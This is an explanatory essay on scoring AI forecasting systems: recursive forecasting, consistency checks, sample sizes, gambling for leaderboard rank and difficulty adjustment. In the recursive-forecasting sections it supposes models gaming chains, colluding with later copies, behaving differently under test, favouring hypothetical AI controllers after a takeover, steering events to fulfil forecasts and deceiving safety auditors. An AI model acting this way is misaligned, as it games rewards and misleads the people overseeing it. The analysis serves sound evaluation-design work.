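The August forecast is rewarded after one month instead of three. If each forecast is the model's honest expectation of the next one, and the October forecast is an honest probability of winning, then the August forecast is also an honest probability of winning. For example, if the model in August assigns equal probability to September forecasts of 80% and 40%, its August forecast should be 60%.

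The method closely resembles *temporal-difference learning*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that adjusts each estimate towards the next one. Its formula is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the estimate in the present situation, s, and V(s′) is the estimate in the next one. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, r is any reward received between the two, and γ discounts later rewards. In the election example, s is 7 August and s′ is 7 September. No reward from the real world arrives between them, so r = 0, and the developers don't discount the future, so γ = 1. With α = 0.1, the August estimate moves from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.61. At the last step, the election result replaces the next estimate, and the October estimate moves from 0.80 to 0.82.

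### Why the last step needs the real outcome

Without the real outcome, a model could give the same forecast every month, whether 5%, 50% or 95%, and never have an error, because its forecasts would only have to agree with each other and not with the election result.

Scoring the last forecast against the real outcome removes any gain from this strategy. If an event has a 60% chance, the expected squared errors of honest forecasts add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 over the whole chain, however early or late the news arrives. A model that ignores the news and says 60% every month has no error in the early months, but its October forecast has an expected error of 0.24. If the developers drop the last step, the model avoids this penalty.

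The final correction also affects the earlier forecasts only indirectly. A September forecast that correctly predicts a badly wrong October forecast still gets a perfect score. The September forecasts will improve only when the model has learned to make better forecasts in October and expects to do so. Arun argues that a model that understands the arrangement will work out that its best strategy is to forecast the real outcome from the start, because a later copy has an incentive to avoid any mistake that an earlier copy can foresee.

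For distant events, developers still have to wait for that outcome. A ten-year question with monthly steps gives its first reward after a month but needs 120 steps to reach an actual event. Until then, the method depends on the model believing that the developers will carry out the last step. If the model suspects it is only taking a test, it may go back to writing whatever looks good immediately. Arun thinks this could be a serious problem for developers who don't have a record of keeping their commitments to AI systems.

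### How a shared bias grows along the chain

Some errors enter a chain only once. If the model has too little knowledge to forecast the election well, its October forecast will be poor, and the earlier forecasts will predict that poor forecast without adding to the error.

A bias that affects every step is more serious. Suppose the reward is based on squared error and an optimistic bias adds two percentage points to each forecast. If the real chance is 60%, the final forecast, in October, is 62%. The September forecast predicts October's and adds two points, giving 64%, and the August forecast is 66% for the same reason. In a chain of 12 monthly forecasts, the first would be 84%. Under the log score, the bias grows exponentially, according to Arun.

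Training works against this bias because each forecast is, on average, two points higher than the next one. This pressure is weak, though Arun expects it to correct the bias quickly. A two-point error adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to the first forecast's expected penalty. If the developers scored that forecast against the real outcome, its 24-point error would add 0.058, or 144 times as much. In many months, news will also move the forecasts by more than two points, so developers may need a large number of chains to notice the pattern.

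An examiner could use a different company's model for the later forecast. This would make it harder for the forecaster to control both forecasts, but models trained on similar text may have the same bias.

### What can go wrong before the chain ends

In recursive forecasting, the forecaster also produces the answers it is scored against, except at the last step. Arun mentions that the forecaster might learn to cooperate with its later copies to make rewards easier to get, but is unsure how serious a problem this would be in practice.

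The developers also have to keep control of the reward until training is complete. Arun's example is a forecast of whether AI systems will take power from people. A model might predict that the AI systems in charge afterwards would control its reward, and give the answer those systems would reward. Recursive forecasting is therefore most useful for events that resolve well before any such loss of control. To learn about the danger of a takeover, developers could ask about earlier warning signs, such as the failure of safeguards meant to contain an AI system. These signs would have to appear early enough for the developers to complete the training.

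A faulty measurement causes a different problem. Suppose developers want to know which inspection method will be best at finding hidden flaws in AI models, and they plan to test each method on models where they have planted flaws. The forecaster scores best by naming the method that will find the planted flaws, even if it expects that method to miss real ones.

Arun also warns of self-fulfilling forecasts, and says the problem may become much harder if the AI acts in the world between forecasts. An agent that predicted in August that its September forecast would be 70% could spend the month helping the candidate. It could also publish encouraging articles for its later copy to read, which would change the next forecast even if they changed no votes. Developers could restrict the model to forecasting, but that would make it much less useful.

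Arun advises against training other AI systems to receive favorable recursive forecasts. If developers rewarded a system for being forecast to pass future safety audits, it could learn to deceive the auditors.

Arun reports no experiment, so the case for recursive forecasting rests on these arguments and its resemblance to temporal-difference learning. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply on questions that resolve within two or three months. They could train one copy of a model on chains of weekly forecasts and another on immediate judgments of quality, then score both copies' earliest forecasts against the real outcomes.

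### Checking whether the answers fit together

A third stand-in score measures whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent, which requires neither a market nor a later forecast. If a model gives version 3.0 a 60% chance of appearing by 30 November and also a 60% chance of not appearing, an examiner can tell immediately that at least one answer is wrong, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automatic test from ten such logical rules.

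They measure an inconsistency by how much money a trader could be certain to make from it. If the model had to buy $1 contracts at its own probabilities, a trader could sell it a "yes" and a "no" for 60 cents each. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out exactly $1, whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues use a more gradual version in which the model's prices move as the trader trades. For forecasts a of "yes" and b of "no", the guaranteed profit is

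−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The score is zero when a + b = 1. Two forecasts of 60% give a score of about 0.04, four times the 0.01 threshold above which a pair counts as failing.

Another rule covers conditional forecasts. If the release has a 60% chance of happening, and a company has a 50% chance of adopting the new version if it is released, the chance of both must be 30%.

To find out whether consistency predicts accuracy, Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles. All the questions had already resolved, but only after the models' training data ended. For each rule, the researchers calculated the correlation between a forecaster's average inconsistency and its Brier score. A correlation near 1 means the more consistent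 forecasters were also more accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chains of two conditions | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rules did best on both sets of questions. The most obvious rule, about an event and its opposite, had a correlation with the wrong sign on the news questions. With ten rules, two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency, some high correlations would appear by luck, so the combined figures are a better guide than the 0.92. The second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

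Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because more capable models do better on both. But scores on a general knowledge test were less closely related to accuracy than consistency was, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The forecasters also varied widely in ability, which makes a correlation easier to find. The best systems on ForecastBench are now much closer together, so consistency may be little help in telling which of them is more accurate.

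A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Always answering 50% satisfies the rule about opposites and two of the other rules. It fails the conditional rule, because 50% of 50% is 25%, but other wrong forecasts can pass every check. Suppose a model bases its forecasts on the false premise that the maintainers have abandoned the library. It gives the release a 5% chance, no release a 95% chance, and every related event a probability consistent with those. If the real chance of release is 70%, the model's expected Brier score on the release is 0.63, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

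Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent under the rules the program used, but they were not reliably more consistent under other rules or more accurate.

An adjustment may achieve little, as with the two 60% forecasts, which the program would change to 50%. If the real chance of a release is 70%, the expected penalty for the "no" forecast falls from 0.30 to 0.25, but the penalty for the "yes" forecast, which answers the original question, rises from 0.22 to 0.25. The average penalty falls by only 0.01.

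A consistency score gives the forecaster no reason to influence the event, because the outcome isn't part of the calculation. But the score depends only on the forecaster's own answers, so a model trained on it can improve its score without learning anything about the world. An agent that remembers its earlier answers could make the later ones match. Paleka and colleagues put each question to the model separately, and they suggest choosing rules at random or having a second AI search for rules the model is likely to break.

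"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" includes a benchmark of 3,000 consistency checks, built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. An examiner can measure a model's consistency on them today and, by storing the forecasts, find out in 2028 whether the more consistent models were also more accurate over a period of years. The paper's tests on events from the summer of 2024 could not establish this.

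## How much a set of resolved questions can show

Scoring against real outcomes avoids the weaknesses of stand-in scores, but a single outcome is very little evidence about the forecaster. A ranking based on few questions can be mostly due to luck, even if no forecaster influenced the events.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose every event in a test has a 70% chance. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. When an event happens, their Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.16, so the first gains 0.07 on the second. When it doesn't, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.36, and the first loses 0.13. Its average lead per question is

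0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The two possible results are 0.20 apart, so the lead on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.0917, about nine times the average lead. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.0917/√n. By convention, a lead is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time between equally accurate forecasters. The expected lead reaches that mark when

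n = (1.96 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 320.

Even with 320 questions, the observed lead falls short about half the time, because luck is as likely to reduce it as to increase it. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead (80% *power*), the expected lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 660.

The earlier examples of hidden forecasts used this same number, 660. In smaller tests, the worse forecaster often gets the better score. Here the worse forecaster says 60%, and scores better whenever fewer than 65% of the events happen. The probability of that is about 35% with ten questions and 12% with 100.

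If a forecaster is wrong by d on events with probability p, the number of questions needed for 80% power is about 31.4 × p(1 − p)/d². Halving the error therefore quadruples the number needed. Forecasts of rare events are especially hard to test. An examiner needs about 3,100 independent questions to show that a forecaster who gives 2% to a series of 1% risks is less accurate than one who gives 1%, and only about 31 of the events will happen.

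Real comparisons can be noisier still. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The professionals led the bots by 1.25 points over 99 questions, and the interval around that lead implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the true lead is 1.25 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,650 such questions.

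### Questions that share a cause

These numbers assume that the outcomes are independent. Paleka and colleagues list 509 ForecastBench questions about whether a share price or similar indicator will be higher on a later date. A stock market crash could make the answer to most of them "no" at once.

If questions come in groups of m, and any two outcomes in a group have a correlation of ρ, the examiner needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many questions as independent outcomes would require. In groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, which raises the number of questions from 660 to about 1,850. A correlation of 0.2 is easy to overlook, because two events that each have a 70% chance would both happen 53% of the time instead of 49%.

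Adding more questions to the same group soon adds little information. At this correlation, a group of ten is worth 3.6 independent questions, a group of 100 is worth 4.8, and no group is worth more than five.

Spreading questions over many topics and dates reduces this problem, but requires more sources and more resolution rules. It can't remove the problem completely, since an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects almost everything. Metaculus also gave some related questions less weight in its ranking of bots. Without the weights, the top ten would have included the same bots, but the eighth and tenth would have swapped places.

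### Gambling for first place

In an extreme case, 100 questions all depend on one event that has a 50% chance of happening. Every answer is yes if the event happens and no if it doesn't, so the 100 questions contain only as much information as one.

| Forecast on all 100 questions | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
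| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The forecaster who puts 100% on one side has twice the honest forecaster's average penalty but still comes first half the time. The forecaster who says 60% comes first just as often, with an average penalty only 0.01 higher than the honest one's. A slight lean is enough against one honest rival, but winning against a field that includes other exaggerators takes a more extreme forecast. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it makes honesty the way to get the best average score, not the way to maximize the chance of finishing first.

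Paleka and colleagues give a less extreme example. A hidden coin flip decides whether each coin in a series will land heads with probability two-thirds or one-third. An honest forecaster says 50% for each coin and has an expected log penalty of 0.69 per flip. One gambler always says two-thirds and another always says one-third. One of them will have an expected penalty of 0.64 per flip and the other 0.87, so over a long series one of the gamblers almost certainly beats the honest forecaster.

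Suppose a system answers questions in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025. An honest forecaster would allow for either candidate winning the presidential election, while a gambler would treat one result as certain. It is unclear whether current models gamble this way, because their answers are often inconsistent. Even without any deliberate gambling, if many models with different biases are tested, the top scorer may simply be the one whose bias matched the election result.

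Prizes for the top places give forecasters a reason to gamble. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with five numerical questions and 30 other players. A player who knew the exact probabilities reached the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them and 17.3% by distorting two of the answers. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled honest forecasters reached the top five less often than unskilled ones. The most successful group was as skilled as the honest forecasters, but each member moved their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random.

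Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. If the number of tickets rises too slowly with the score, players have little reason to work hard, and if it rises too steeply, they again have a reason to gamble. A lottery also can't share out the prestige of first place, which may matter more to an AI company than the money. Sempere and Lawsen therefore suggest keeping winners anonymous, but then nobody could use the contest to choose a model.

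Using more questions also weakens the incentive, but only if they don't all depend on the same unknown outcome. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date. Changing only the resolution dates isn't enough, because a forecaster working in September 2024 faces the same undecided election whether the questions resolve in March or June.

With ten rounds that each depend on a different coin flip, the forecaster who bets everything beats the honest one only if it loses at most two, which happens 5.5% of the time. The one who says 60% can lose four, so it finishes ahead 38% of the time. Repetition therefore removes reckless gamblers much faster than mild ones, though mild gambling also distorts the forecasts less. Ten rounds of three months take two and a half years, and by then the models are obsolete.

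### The best of many entries

If all the questions depend on one event, a developer with two entries can guarantee that one of them gets a perfect score by having one predict with certainty that the event will happen and the other that it won't.

Multiple entries can also produce a misleading winner even when nobody gambles. Suppose 20 entries are equally accurate, and luck moves each one's average Brier score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The best-scoring entry will on average look 0.009 better than it is, which is nearly the gap between the forecasters who said 70% and 60%. Suppose also that all 20 entries only equal some fixed standard, and an examiner tests separately whether each one beats it. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

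Superforecasters raised this objection to ForecastBench in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI systems enter every two weeks, and one respondent, referring to the human score, expected that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". One developer can also submit several entries. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three submissions from the company Torchcast were at the top of the preliminary leaderboard in July 2026.

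The same problem arose when Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market price. Of these, 437 were significantly worse than the market before any correction. If none of the other 90 had a real advantage, luck alone would make about two look significantly better. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were the only two that did. To count as significant, an entry picked from 527 for its good score would need a p-value of about 0.0001.

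Dominus argues that these two results don't need correcting because other people had already singled out both forecasters. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose place in the comparison did not depend on their score. It is much less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out for doing well on the same leaderboard.

An organiser can limit the number of entries, or make each developer name its main entry before any results are known. A strict limit means fewer ideas get tested, and a developer may evade it by entering under another name. Metaculus used a different safeguard when it compared bots with professionals. It chose the ten bots for its team by their scores on questions the professionals hadn't answered, then measured the team on the 99 shared questions. Bots that had been lucky in the first set had no advantage in the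 second. The drawback was that choosing the team used up two-thirds of the scored questions.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Much of the luck in a score affects everyone who answers the same questions. If a surprising event happens, nearly all forecasters score badly on it. A *paired comparison* removes this shared luck by calculating the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question and averaging the differences.

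The first ForecastBench results show how much a paired comparison helps. In the preprint by Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.018, with 95% intervals of 0.073 to 0.112 for the superforecasters' score and 0.090 to 0.132 for Claude's. If the two scores were independent, intervals this wide would give a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference, but the paired comparison gave 0.01.

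Karger and colleagues calculated that figure by *bootstrapping*, which repeatedly draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap each time. Bosse and colleagues used the same method on their 1,499 machine-written questions. The intervals for GPT-5 (0.141 to 0.157) and GPT-5 Mini (0.146 to 0.163) overlap heavily, but GPT-5 was better in 99.1% of the redrawn sets.

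A bootstrap that draws single questions treats them as independent, so it may understate the uncertainty. In the set by Bosse and colleagues, 121 questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, these questions would give about as much information as five independent ones. Drawing whole topics or weeks at a time allows for this and usually gives wider intervals. ForecastBench's early results also counted some questions twice, because each data question had separate scores for the answers after seven and 30 days.

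Paired comparisons are expensive to repeat because every forecaster has to answer the same questions at about the same time. For each new round, the organiser has to recruit the human experts again and keep old models running.

Publishing the uncertainty in scores takes little effort, but it often shows that a leaderboard has no clear winner. The average scores of Metaculus's top ten bots ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus concluded that none was clearly ahead of the others.

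### Adjusting for difficulty and missing answers

When forecasters answer different questions, the one with the easier questions has an advantage. *An IRT forecasting model* makes this objection to average Brier scores and proposes estimating the forecasters' skill and the events' difficulty together. Forecasters can also improve their average by skipping hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average score of 0.16 should skip every event with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly, because their expected score on it is above 0.16, which is worse.

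ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error. On data questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, it uses a *two-way fixed effects* model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's general accuracy and a question's difficulty. Suppose an old model scores 0.12 on the 2024 questions and 0.15 on the 2026 ones, so the newer questions appear to be 0.03 harder. If superforecasters scored 0.10 in 2024 and a new model scores 0.12 in 2026, the new model's adjusted score is 0.09, which ranks it above the superforecasters.

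This adjustment assumes that the old model was equally good on both dates. If it did worse in 2026 only because its knowledge was out of date, the questions weren't harder, and the adjustment makes the new model look better than it is. ForecastBench limits this error by leaving models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Comparing 2024 with 2026 then requires a series of intermediate models, and each step adds some error.

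Dominus reports that in the institute's own simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score. However, the adjusted score on market questions still depends on the mix of questions. The average forecaster scores 0.035 better relative to the market when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. This is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, so a different mix of questions could in principle have created that lead. The effect is much smaller for strong forecasters, and correcting for the superforecasters' own mix of questions changes their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

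The published index can also change when no forecast has, so scores from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because ForecastBench adds back the market's average error, which had risen by 37%.

Metaculus adjusts for difficulty by comparing each bot with the others on the same question, so an average performance earns zero. Sempere and Lawsen warn that this kind of scoring lets a forecaster make its own forecasts look better by using puppet accounts to enter bad ones on the same questions. This tactic doesn't affect ForecastBench's comparison with the market price, but someone who moves the price can still distort it.

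The two benchmarks also treat missing answers differently. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score, so a skipped question adds nothing, and a bot can't win by being lucky on a few questions. Two bots had average scores good enough for the top five but finished 41st and 21st because they had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. ForecastBench now requires answers to 95% of the questions and fills in any missing answers with 50%. An honest forecaster gains nothing by skipping a question under this rule, because the expected penalty for its own forecast is never higher than for a forecast of 50%.
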